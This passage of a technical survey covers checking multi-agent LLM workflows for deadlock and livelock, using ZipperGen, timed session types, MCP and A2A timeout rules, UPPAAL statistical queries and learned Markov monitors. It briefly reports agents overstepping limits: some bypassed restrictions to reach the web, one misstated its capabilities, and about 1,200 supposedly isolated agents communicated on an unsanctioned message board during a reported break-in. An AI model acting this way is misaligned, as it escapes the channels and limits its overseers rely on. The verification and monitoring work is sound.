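The same guarantee holds if a language model writes the workflow at run time, since ZipperGen derives the agents' programs in the same way. In a small test, six older models had to distribute an arithmetic calculation among three agents, with up to eight attempts in each of ten trials. If the calculation involved a division by zero, the whole answer was to be 0. ZipperGen accepted GPT-4.1's first attempt every time, so all ten workflows were free of deadlock, but only six gave the right answer. The other four treated only the faulty division as 0 and returned −10. Three smaller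 models never wrote a workflow that ZipperGen accepted.

The language's main limitation for the hand-off between the planner and the coder is that it has no timeouts. The paper leaves timeouts, and language-model calls that never return, to future work. The method therefore cannot express the variants of the hand-off that depended on a timeout, or check whether 31 seconds is long enough. It also fixes the order in which each agent reads its messages, so a slow reviewer can hold up an orchestrator that already has the executor's result in its inbox.

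### A monitor for decisions based on old information

Agents may also make a bad decision because a message is still on its way. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions on past events. In the main example, one agent tests a patch, another scans it for security problems, and a third decides whether to merge it. The third may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure, the scan has cleared the patch, and both results concern the current version.

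The merging agent cannot respond to a failure until information about it arrives. Each condition therefore refers only to events that could have been reported to the agent through some chain of messages. Every agent records how many steps of each other agent have been reported to it. Every message carries this list of counts, called a vector clock, and the latest values that the conditions need. When a message arrives with a higher count for some agent, the recipient replaces its record for that agent with the one in the message. Bollig proved, again with Lean, that each agent's local evaluation of a condition always agrees with the condition's formal meaning.

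The monitor adds little overhead. In the patch example, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a synthetic test with 32 agents, it added 17 kilobytes.

For the hand-off, such a condition could replace task numbers by making the planner reject a late result from an earlier task. It would not break a deadlock, because the monitor evaluates a condition when an agent reaches a branch or a loop, and an agent waiting for a lost message never reaches one. The monitor also cannot prevent a merge if the message reporting a failed test is still in transit.

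### Timeouts in session types

Session types allow a proof to include timeouts without needing a search. A session type specifies which messages a program may exchange and in what order, and a type checker checks the program against it before the program runs. Timed session types also specify when each message may be sent.

*Timeout Asynchronous Session Types* (2024) explains why earlier timed session types could not express a timeout. A planner that either receives a result or times out and sends a cancellation has a mixed choice, which is a choice between receiving and sending. Mixed choices are dangerous because both sides may send at once. For example, the planner might cancel just as the coder sends its result, and the two agents would then follow different branches of the protocol.

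Deadlock freedom is undecidable in general when messages wait in queues, so earlier work guaranteed it through a set of restrictions, including a ban on mixed choices. *Timeout Asynchronous Session Types* uses time limits to make mixed choices safe. For example, the coder might be allowed to send a result only before 30 seconds, and the planner to cancel only from 30 seconds on, so the two never send at the same moment. A result sent at 29.9 seconds can still arrive after the cancellation, though, so a real implementation would have to allow for delivery time, as variant D of the hand-off did.

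*Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* (2024) proves deadlock freedom for sessions with more than two participants, whether they reach their specified end or are cancelled by a timeout. Each program may play only one role in one session, so the theorem does not cover a coder that serves two planners in separate sessions. In that case, each planner could end up waiting for the other's session to finish.

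Both papers are about ordinary programs. A type checker could be applied to a wrapper that lets only listed messages through to the other agents, though not to the language model itself. Session types could then cover the timeouts that ZipperGen leaves out. They would not measure how often the agents time out, and a workflow in which every session ends in cancellation would satisfy the theorem.

### Shared data and recorded runs

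A workflow without deadlocks can still produce wrong results if its agents overwrite each other's data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, so the first agent books the wrong flight.

Khan describes this fault and three others in TLA+. The others involve a tool that has disappeared since the agent chose it, work based on data that another agent later withdrew, and tool effects that happen in the wrong order. TLC found an example of each in models with two agents, at most two pieces of shared data and at most four operations. Khan's model assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas the choice in the hand-off model is free.

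One remedy for the stale booking is for an agent to lock the data from when it reads until it writes. This meets two of the four conditions for deadlock, exclusive use and hold-and-wait. In Khan's tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, locking cost up to 1.6 and 2.3 times as much as running without protection. The other remedy lets agents work without locks and discards an agent's output if the data has changed in the meantime. This cost much less, adding about 8% on one workload, and agents do not hold locks while they generate text. But an agent whose data keeps changing may have to start again each time, which is a livelock. Khan proves that the remedies prevent the stale booking but not that every agent eventually finishes.

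*AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as a free choice within a finite-state machine, much as the hand-off model does. It provides 23 requirement templates, including one that requires every request to an external tool to get a response. The evaluation, however, applied the templates to recorded runs. On 15 scenarios, each with a safe counterpart, AgentVerify was right in 86.67% of cases. The best alternative reached 80%, a difference of one scenario in 15. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

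A recorded run can show that a requirement failed once, but it cannot rule out a deadlock in another run. Even a deadlock within the recording is hard to recognise, because a request without a response may only be waiting for a slow tool. A deadline would resolve this ambiguity. AgentVerify's live monitor sets deadlines, but it counts them in steps and checks them only when a new event occurs. If all the agents are waiting for one another, no further event occurs, so such a monitor cannot detect the deadlock without its own timer.

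## Whether deployed agent systems meet the model's assumptions

A proof about a modelled workflow carries over to the running agents only if the real system behaves as the modeller assumed. For a UPPAAL proof, this means that

- the model includes every agent and every channel between agents,
- every wait with a time limit in the model also has that limit in the real system,
- the model lists every outcome that an agent can produce, and
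- the agents and the code around them take only steps that the model allows.

Current protocols make it fairly easy to list outcomes, but they set no firm time limit on most waits. Agents also often break rules that exist only in their prompts.

### Agents and channels missing from the model

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, analysed more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or organisations had to work together. Each agent ran in its own container, and a hub relayed their messages. The hub's settings determined which agents could contact each other, so a modeller could get the list of channels from those settings.

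The wording of the task mainly determined which of these channels the agents used. Agents often contacted nobody unless the task named the documents that another agent held. A model can allow for this by including every permitted channel and leaving each contact as a free choice, so that the proof still holds if someone rewrites the prompt.

Newly added agents are harder to model. In one family of scenarios, specialist agents joined the team over time, which often disrupted hand-offs that had worked before. Some agents also bypassed their restrictions, for example by accessing the web when they were not supposed to. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents'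 behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). A model based on the system's design would not have included that channel. The model's list of channels is reliable only if network rules and credentials block all others.

### Protocol rules on waiting

Many agents communicate through two standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. Both distinguish between required ("must"), recommended ("should") and optional ("may") software behavior.

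The table translates the main rules on waiting into guards and invariants. The rules come from Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) and *Tasks*, which defines an extension for slow tool calls, and from the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. None of the time limits is mandatory.

| Rule | In the model | Does it limit the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP: a sender should set a timeout for every request | invariant `x <= T` on Waiting; edge out with guard `x >= T` | only if the client sets one |
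| MCP: a progress message may restart the timeout | edge on `progress?` that resets `x` | no, it can extend the wait forever |
| MCP: a maximum should apply despite progress | second clock `z`, not reset by progress; invariant `z <= M`; edge out with guard `z >= M` | only if the client enforces it |
| MCP Tasks: a server may fail a task once its lifetime `L` is over | edge to Failed with guard `t >= L`; no invariant | no |
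| MCP Tasks and A2A: a task may stop to ask for input | location InputRequired without an invariant; the client's answer leads out | no |
| A2A: a blocking call returns when the task ends or needs input | Waiting without an invariant | no |
| A2A: an attempt to deliver a notification should time out, ideally after 10 to 30 seconds | invariant `w <= 30` on the notifying agent | only the attempt, not the recipient's wait |

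MCP sets no values for $T$ and $M$, so the modeller has to take them from the client's configuration. With $T = 30$ and $M = 300$, the wait ends within 300 seconds however many progress messages arrive. If the client restarts its timeout but enforces no maximum, a tool that reports progress every 29 seconds can keep it waiting forever. A leads-to query detects this endless wait, but `A[] not deadlock` does not.

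When a timeout expires, an MCP client should cancel the request and ignore any response that arrives later. For the planner and the coder, this is a version of variant F in which the planner accepts a late result but discards it. The coder can always deliver, so it never gets stuck, but the task may never finish. If the planner times out after 15 seconds and the coder always takes 20, the planner will discard every result and try again.

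The server may ignore the cancellation if it cannot stop the work. It should free the resources involved, but this too is only a recommendation. A faithful model therefore needs an edge on which the coder keeps working and holds its file lock after the planner gives up. If the planner's next attempt needs the same file, it will have to wait for the abandoned attempt to release the lock.

With the Tasks extension, a slow tool call can return a task ID immediately, and the client polls the server for the task's status. Because of this polling, `A[] not deadlock` can miss two tasks that are stuck waiting for each other, just as it did with the log-reading monitor. An engineer needs a leads-to query or a deadline to catch them. The client can stop waiting at any time by sending a cancellation and forgetting the task, but the server may keep working on it.

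A2A calls block by default, but the rule about input removes the original deadlock between the planner and the coder. When the coder needs to know which database to use, it sets the task's state to "input required", and the planner's call returns with the question. The agents can still deadlock while following the protocol if the coder instead sends the question to the planner as a new task and the planner accepts no tasks during a call. Each agent then waits for the other's task to end.

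The A2A specification is inconsistent about whether the send operation blocks. One passage requires it to return immediately, but the definition of its settings makes it wait by default. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* contains the same definition. Products also differ. The endpoint described in Vectara's *A2A Protocol* blocks until the task ends or is interrupted, for example by a request for input. The client described in Workato's *A2A Protocol* polls every minute and returns the result when the task reaches a terminal state. "Input required" is not a terminal state, so unless the client handles requests for input separately, it could keep polling a task that is waiting for its answer.

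### Measured delays and enforced limits

If the protocol sets no limit, a modeller might measure how long calls take and use the longest time as the invariant. This is unsound, because a later call can take longer. Suppose the modeller measures $n$ calls and the workflow then makes $m$ more under the same conditions. Each of the $n + m$ calls is equally likely to be the longest, so the probability that the workflow exceeds the measured maximum is

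$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

After 1,000 measurements, a workflow that makes 500 calls has a one in three chance of exceeding the maximum.

Conditions also change as agents are added. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes experiments at Cursor in which several hundred coding agents shared one large machine. When hundreds of them compiled code at the same time, the disk became a bottleneck and slowed the whole system, so timings measured with two agents would have been far too short. Task length varies even more. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* compares agents that run for ten minutes with agents that run for ten hours, and cites internal tests at Anthropic that lasted more than 30 hours.

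A high percentile of call times is no safer as an invariant, though it can be a sensible timeout. If the timeout is set at the 99th percentile, one call in 100 will exceed it. A workflow with 100 independent calls then has a 63% chance of at least one timeout, so the model must include what the agents do after a timeout.

An invariant is sound only if the software enforces it with a timer. Without such a timer, no planner timeout could make variant D of the hand-off safe. The timer must run outside the call it limits, because a hung call cannot stop itself. To justify an invariant on the coder's work, the timer must also stop the coder, whereas an MCP timeout may end only the planner's wait. Lin reports that Cursor's agents sometimes wrote code that leaked memory or deadlocked, and that the system needed explicit process-management tools to recover.

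### Outcomes that the protocols list

A language model can write anything, but the A2A and MCP protocols reduce its output to a few task states. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees both protocols, explains that an A2A client sees only a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through. It cannot see the agent's tools, memory or plan. A2A defines eight states and a ninth for "unknown", while MCP's Tasks extension defines five. These states suit a timed automaton well because each can be a location.

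Task states carry little information about the content of the results. In MCP, a task counts as completed even if the tool returned an error. One of the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. A proof that the planner always receives a result does not distinguish either case from a correct answer.

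The planner also has outcomes that a modeller could easily miss. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final work before other agents had replied, and more often in larger teams. In the hand-off model, this would be an extra edge from WaitResult to Done that needs no result. The query used there, `A[] (deadlock imply Planner.Done)`, would still pass, because it treats any arrival at Done as a proper ending. With a variable `pending` that counts unanswered requests, the engineer can check this separately:

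`A[] (Planner.Done imply pending == 0)`

### Agents that misused their locks

Cursor's experiments also produced one of the clearest accounts of agents blocking one another. In the first design, all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some requested it when they already had it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, and better prompts did not help.

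A model in which every agent releases the lock within a minute would have passed a deadlock check. If the modeller adds an edge on which an agent never releases the lock, the check can find the state in which all the others wait forever. It would not report the slowdown, because a system is not deadlocked just because most of its agents are waiting most of the time. It would also miss the agents that wrote without the lock, unless the modeller had included that behaviour too.

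A lock service can enforce in code what the prompts did not, by taking the lock back after $L$ seconds. This justifies the invariant $h \le L$ on the location where an agent holds the lock. The file store must also reject changes from any agent without the lock, since an agent may not notice that its lock has expired. TraceFix's monitor enforces permissions in a similar way, but it does not enforce the order of steps.

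Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose software that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. Structured protocols raised the agreement rates of the two models tested from about 97% and 93.3% to 100%, a gain of only one or two trials out of 30 per condition. In an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy, one model bid its true value in every trial and the other in 3.3% of trials. Software can keep agents within the rules, but it does not determine which of the permitted choices they make, so the UPPAAL model must allow all of them.

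### Failures in recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts 14 types of failure into three groups, which cover system design, misalignment between agents, and ending tasks and checking results. System design problems make up 44.2% of the failures. In the breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%.

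None of the 14 types is deadlock, but three of them overlap with what UPPAAL can check:

| Type of failure | Share | Check that might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | leads-to query or deadline |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | leads-to query or deadline |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | deadlock query, if another agent is still waiting |

Together these types make up 34.3% of the failures. A check would probably find a much smaller share, because an agent can repeat its own work without exchanging any messages, and can stop too early without leaving another agent waiting. A model of coordination would not help with most of the other types, which concern content, such as disobeying the task or failing to ask for clarification.

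These figures don't show that deadlock is rare in deployed systems. Several of the frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, have a central orchestrator, so agents have less opportunity to wait for one another. Runs that hang may also be missing from a collection of finished runs. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail in different ways.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more recent models in a setting without a central orchestrator. They describe agents that kept asking others for information after learning that it was unavailable, and whole teams that did this endlessly and never submitted anything. They call some of these cases deadlocks, but the agents are still acting, so livelock is the more accurate term. They also note that current A2A software cannot distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. To avoid deadlocks, their hub returned a notice when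 a wait timed out, so their runs probably contain fewer deadlocks than runs without that feature would. They do not report how often each failure occurred.

Cursor had a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes planners that repeatedly undid each other's changes to the same files. A deadlock query would not have detected this problem. In one run of the older system, agents caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the team paused it in its second hour. A single file had 7,771 conflicts and changes from 1,173 agents.

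The redesigned system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, but one of the fixes introduces a new wait. When agents report that a file has grown too large, the system blocks further changes to it while another agent splits it. If that agent fails and nothing lifts the block, every agent that needs to change the file will be stuck. A small model with one file, two workers and the agent that splits the file would be enough to check this.

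### From a few agents to thousands

The protocols that Xia and colleagues checked had three to seven agents. Lin's browser project used thousands, usually with several hundred active at once. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if those agents were interchangeable, with four locations each and no clocks, they would have about 167 billion combinations of locations, compared with 286 for ten such agents.

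An engineer can still check a pattern that such a system repeats. In Cursor's final design for the browser project, a planner creates tasks and workers pick them up. Each worker has its own copy of the code, contacts no other agent, and submits a single hand-off when it is done. The planner receives the hand-off as a new message, even if the planner had already finished. A planner with a large job can create subplanners, which work in the same way. A model of one planner and one worker would be about as small as the model of the two-agent hand-off.

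Extending the result to the whole system takes a separate argument, which needs three conditions:

1. Agents wait only for agents below them in the tree.
2. Every worker stops within a limit that the software enforces.
3. Agents share no other resource that they might have to wait for.

The argument then goes up the tree one level at a time. Workers always finish, by the second condition. To check a planner, the engineer replaces everything below it with a simple automaton that always replies within some time $B_k$, where $k$ is the number of levels below. If the planner then always finishes within $B_{k+1}$, the same automaton with the new limit can stand for it at the next level. For a planner that needs at most $P$ minutes for its own work, runs its tasks in parallel and tries each one up to $r$ times,

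$$B_{k+1} = P + rB_k.$$

If a worker is allowed 20 minutes, a planner is allowed 10 minutes for its own work, and each task gets two attempts, the limits for three levels of planners are 50, 110 and 230 minutes, from lowest to highest. A planner's timeout for a task must be longer than the limit of the agent that performs it, so using the same timeout at every level would not work.

The result of the one-worker check holds for any number of workers only if the planner handles each task separately, giving each its own record and timer. A shared timer could cause the same fault as in the conveyor-belt model.

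The third condition is the hardest to meet. Git and Cargo, which Cursor's agents used to store and build code, have their own shared locks. If every agent requests its locks in the same fixed order, no circle of waiting agents can form, however many agents are running, because at least one agent in the circle would have to break the order. The engineer therefore needs to check the order only once for each kind of agent. A limit on the number of running agents needs a separate argument, because planners that keep their places while they wait can leave none for the workers.

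A system that meets all three conditions may still lose a task. Cursor's root planner has no information on whether any worker has picked up its tasks, so a lost task would block no agent and a deadlock check would miss it. A leads-to query from a task's creation to its hand-off would catch this, provided that workers remain available. Rare faults also matter at this scale, since Lin's system made 10 million tool calls in a week and a fault affecting one call in a million would have occurred about ten times.

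## Random outputs and delays, and what sampling can show about deadlock

A deadlock that occurs once in a million runs matters to a company that runs its workflow millions of times a week, but hardly matters to a team that runs it twice a day. UPPAAL's symbolic checker treats outputs as free choices, without probabilities, so if a workflow passes, nobody has to measure how often each output occurs. An engineer needs a probability when a deadlock is possible and hard to remove, or when it occurs only after a long series of unlikely outputs.

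Dantas and colleagues describe treating a language model either as a free choice inside a finite model or as a source of random outputs in a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a state machine in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. UPPAAL's statistical engine adds probabilities to timed automata. It simulates many random runs and estimates an event's probability from how many of them include the event.

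### How the engine draws a run

UPPAAL's documentation gives the procedure for each step of a run:

1. Every automaton draws a delay. If an invariant limits its stay in the current location, the delay is uniform over the permitted times. Otherwise it is exponential, with a rate that the modeller sets.
2. The automaton with the shortest delay acts. If several tie, the engine picks one at random.
3. That automaton takes one of its possible edges, each with equal probability. If the edge splits into weighted branches, a branch with weight $w_i$ has probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$.

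*Uppaal SMC Tutorial* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one automaton acts within 1 time unit and another within 2. The first acts before the second with probability 0.75.

In the hand-off, the coder can leave Work between 5 and 20 seconds after starting, so the engine picks a moment uniformly from that interval. The coder then sends either a result or a question, each with probability one half. This even split is the engine's default rather than an estimate of how often the coder asks questions. To make only one in 100 messages a question, the modeller has to add an edge with branches weighted 99 and 1.

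The default delays can mislead just as much. Suppose the planner in variant D times out after 25 seconds. A question then leads to deadlock if the coder asks it more than 15 seconds after the hand-off, because the coder's guess follows 10 seconds later. With uniform delays, a third of the questions lead to deadlock. If 90% of real questions came between 5 and 10 seconds and the rest were spread evenly between 10 and 20, only one in 20 would.

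An exponential delay is a poor model of a language-model call. Its most likely values are the shortest ones, so with a mean of 10 seconds, about 10% of calls would finish within the first second. It is also memoryless, so a call that had already run for a minute would need another 10 seconds on average, the same as a new call. A real call takes time to generate its text, and one that has run far longer than usual may be hung.

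David and colleagues show how to replace the defaults. When the automaton enters a location, a function draws and stores a duration, and the automaton leaves when its clock reaches that value. Their example draws from a normal distribution, but the function could instead pick from a list of measured call times. Such measurements are acceptable here, although they could not justify an invariant in a proof.

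The statistical engine can also create and remove automata during a run, which the exhaustive search cannot do. A model of a planner that starts a varying number of coders therefore doesn't need a fixed pool of inactive ones.

### Deadlock as a missed deadline

The engine assumes that sending is never blocked, because either the channel is a broadcast channel or some automaton is always ready to receive. It also assumes that the model has no timelock. Variant D with the 25-second timeout breaks both assumptions in its deadlocked state, where no automaton can receive the coder's guess and time cannot advance.

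David and colleagues explain how to convert a binary channel by declaring it as broadcast and adding a variable that records the receiver's location, so that the sender can check whether the receiver is ready. This fails if the receiver must leave its location by a deadline and can leave only by receiving. The planner avoids that problem because it can leave WaitResult by timing out.

The coder needs one more change, a location called Blocked with no invariant. It goes there when its guess is due and the planner isn't listening, and it can still send the guess if the planner listens again. Time can now pass, so a deadlock becomes a run in which nothing more happens. If every run starts with the hand-off, the engineer can ask

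`Pr[<=300]([] not Planner.Done)`

which estimates the probability that the planner has no result after 300 seconds.

This query also counts livelocks and slow tasks. Repeating it with a limit of 3,000 seconds helps to separate out the slow tasks, since most of them will have finished by then. If the engineer already knows the stuck state, `Pr[<=300](<> Coder.Blocked)` is more specific. In variant D, the coder never leaves Blocked.

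A run ends only when simulated time reaches 300 seconds. If the model allows unlimited progress messages in a single instant, the run may never end. David and colleagues note that limiting the number of steps instead, as in `Pr[#<=1000](...)`, guarantees that every run ends.

### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's bound gives a number of runs that is sufficient for any model. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a risk of at most $\alpha$ that the interval misses the true value, it takes

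$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ that is 18,445. The formula contains nothing about the model, so the number is the same for two agents and for two thousand. Each run takes longer with more agents, but the simulator keeps only the current state in memory, so it avoids the limit that stopped the exhaustive search of the election model.

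An error of 0.01 is far too large for estimating the rate of a rare deadlock. If the true rate is $p$, $n$ runs all avoid the deadlock with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1/10{,}000$, this probability falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs. After 30,000 runs without a deadlock, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper limit after $n$ runs without a deadlock is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such runs.

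According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, the tool uses the Clopper–Pearson method rather than Hoeffding's bound. This method calculates an exact interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. UPPAAL updates the interval after each run and stops once it is narrow enough, which takes fewer runs when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
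| within 0.05 | Hoeffding | 738 |
| within 0.05, probability near one half | UPPAAL | 411 |
| within 0.05, event never occurs | UPPAAL | 72 |
| within 0.01 | Hoeffding | 18,445 |
| below 0.0001, event never occurs | one-sided limit | about 30,000 |
| below 0.0001, event never occurs | UPPAAL's two-sided limit | about 36,900 |

The last two rows differ because a two-sided interval splits the 5% risk between its ends. With no events in $n$ runs, the interval's upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

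The third row is a trap. UPPAAL's default is $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so it may stop after 72 runs without a deadlock and report an interval from 0 to 0.05. A deadlock that occurs once in 1,000 runs would escape 93% of such checks. The engineer can reduce $\varepsilon$ or set the number of runs directly, using the form in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries*:

`Pr[<=300; 37000]([] not Planner.Done)`

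Testing a probability against a threshold can take fewer runs than estimating it. Adding `<= 0.01` to the query makes UPPAAL test whether the probability is at most 1%, and the test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a railway example from David and colleagues, estimating a probability took 383 runs, while confirming that it exceeded 0.2 took 49 to 67. The test ignores differences within a margin around the threshold. For a threshold of 0.0001, that margin has to be smaller than 0.0001, which again requires many runs.

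### The deadlock at exactly 30 seconds

With a 30-second planner timeout, variant D deadlocks only if the coder asks at one particular instant. Under a uniform delay, the probability of this is zero, so random runs cannot be expected to find the deadlock, however many are made. The exhaustive search does find it. Even a fault with a positive probability can be so rare that exhaustive search is the better method, as Dolog and colleagues found with their network schedule.

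Sampling can find the deadlock when messages are delayed. If delivery takes half a second, one question in 30 falls in the last half second of the coder's 15-second range and causes the deadlock. If the coder asks a question on one task in 100, one run in 3,000 deadlocks. It takes about 9,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a deadlock, and a check that stopped after 72 runs would miss it 98% of the time.

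The probability of deadlock can be above zero even if messages arrive instantly. Suppose a timer cuts off the coder's work at 20 seconds and the coder then asks its question. Every task that reaches the cut-off produces a question at exactly 20 seconds, so both timeouts expire together at 30. The engine picks their order at random, so half of these runs deadlock. If 5% of tasks reach the cut-off, the estimate is 2.5% instead of zero. Timers are common in agent workflows, and they concentrate events at particular moments, which a uniform delay does not model.

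### Where the probabilities come from

The weights have to come from recorded runs, and they are uncertain too. If the coder asked a question in 12 of 1,000 recorded tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.6% to 2.1%. With the 25-second timeout and uniform delays, a third of the questions lead to deadlock, so the range for the deadlock rate is about 0.2% to 0.7%. A million simulated runs would not narrow this range, because UPPAAL's confidence interval covers only the error from simulating a finite number of runs.

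The recorded tasks also have to resemble future ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between attempts at one task from uncertainty across tasks. Running each of ten tasks a hundred times gives precise estimates for those ten but little information about other tasks.

Measured rates apply only to the system that produced them. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) calculates Clopper–Pearson intervals for agent runs, conditional on a fixed model, fixed software and a fixed way of drawing random seeds. In DPBench, for example, deadlock rates changed greatly with the prompt and the model. Anyone who edits a prompt or changes the model version should therefore measure the weights again.

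Outputs within one run are not independent either, because each call depends on the conversation so far. Suppose the coder asks a question on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, four questions in a row would have probability $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$. But perhaps 20% of tasks are ambiguous, and the coder always asks about those and never about the others. Then four questions in a row have probability 20%, which is 125 times as high. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general inequality. If the probability $p$ varies from task to task, then

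$$\mathbb{E}[p^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[p])^k,$$

with equality for $k \ge 2$ only if $p$ is always the same. This weakens the argument that an endless loop of questions is too improbable to matter.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many failures a system will have by treating every call as an independent trial. This assumption doesn't affect the average number of failures, because averages add up whether or not the calls are independent. But it can distort estimates of deadlock, which usually requires several outputs to coincide, because dependence between calls changes how often they do.

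### Agents that share a language model

Suppose five dining philosophers are each equally likely to reach first for the left or the right fork. If they choose independently, all five pick the same side in one round out of 16, which leaves each with one fork. If they always make the same choice, they all end up with one fork in every round. A log of any single agent would look the same in both cases. UPPAAL draws each automaton's choices separately, so it would report one in 16 unless the model linked those choices.

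Agents that run on the same language model are probably closer to the second case, as DPBench suggests. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly argues that a single systematic failure may disable several safety layers at once if they share a model. Delays can also be linked, because an overloaded provider slows every agent that uses it.

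A modeller can represent such links with a shared variable, such as whether the task is ambiguous or the provider is slow, which the model sets at random at the start of each run. UPPAAL allows weights to depend on variables, so its value can affect all the agents. Someone still has to estimate how strong the link is.

A more cautious approach is to assume the worst possible correlation between timeouts. If two agents each time out in 1% of runs, both do so in 0.01% of runs if their timeouts are independent, but in 1% if they always coincide. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds of this kind for violations of security policies, and they hold for any correlation. Such bounds may be too high to be useful, but they cannot underestimate the risk by wrongly assuming independence.

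### Models learned from recorded runs

Calling the real language model during each simulated run would avoid estimating weights. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) tried this with one language-model agent in a larger simulation. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the version without a language model. At that speed, 30,000 runs one after another would take about 155 days.

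Several projects instead learn a probabilistic model from an agent's recorded runs, or traces. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds a Markov decision process, which leaves the agent's choice of tool open and gives each outcome of a tool call a probability. The program updates these probabilities as the agent works, and the model checker Storm calculates results such as the highest chance of success or the lowest expected number of steps. A very high number of steps would suggest a loop. Koohestani demonstrated it on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, using states defined by hand. The paper's figures, such as a 75% chance that the agent searches the code after forming a hypothesis, illustrate the method and don't measure its accuracy.

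In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-made states with a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent uses next. They tested it on a simple program that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. It detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but raised many false alarms about the balance. The planned step for refining the states was not yet working.

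The largest evaluation is of *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in August 2025 under the title *Pro2Guard*. It learned a Markov chain for each simulated household task from 30 traces, with an agent that used GPT-4o mini. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

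| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

These results show that a rough model can be useful as an alarm, but not that its probabilities are reliable. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence would require between 530 and 100,000 traces for each household task. Even that guarantee assumes that the chosen states contain everything relevant about the past.

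With so few traces, the learned probability of a deadlock that nobody has yet seen depends almost entirely on how the method handles steps that never occurred. Suppose an agent has been in a certain state 30 times and has always continued normally, but could in principle have got stuck. Koohestani and colleagues treat an unobserved step as impossible, so their model gives a probability of 0. Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every valid step, which with two possible steps gives $1/32$, or about 3%. The data are compatible with any probability up to about 10%.

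*Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds tests of whether a Markov chain fits the traces. A memory test checks whether the previous step helps to predict the next one when the current step is already known, and a timing test compares the predicted and observed times to success. On 15 artificial data sets in which the previous step mattered, the memory test rejected the Markov chain every time, but the timing test found no problem. On seven other artificial sets, with 200 traces for fitting and 200 for testing, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. Markov chains generated those traces, so the result doesn't establish that agents behave like one. *ATLAS* (2026) infers hidden states from the sequence of steps instead of fixing them in advance, which may capture more of an agent's history.

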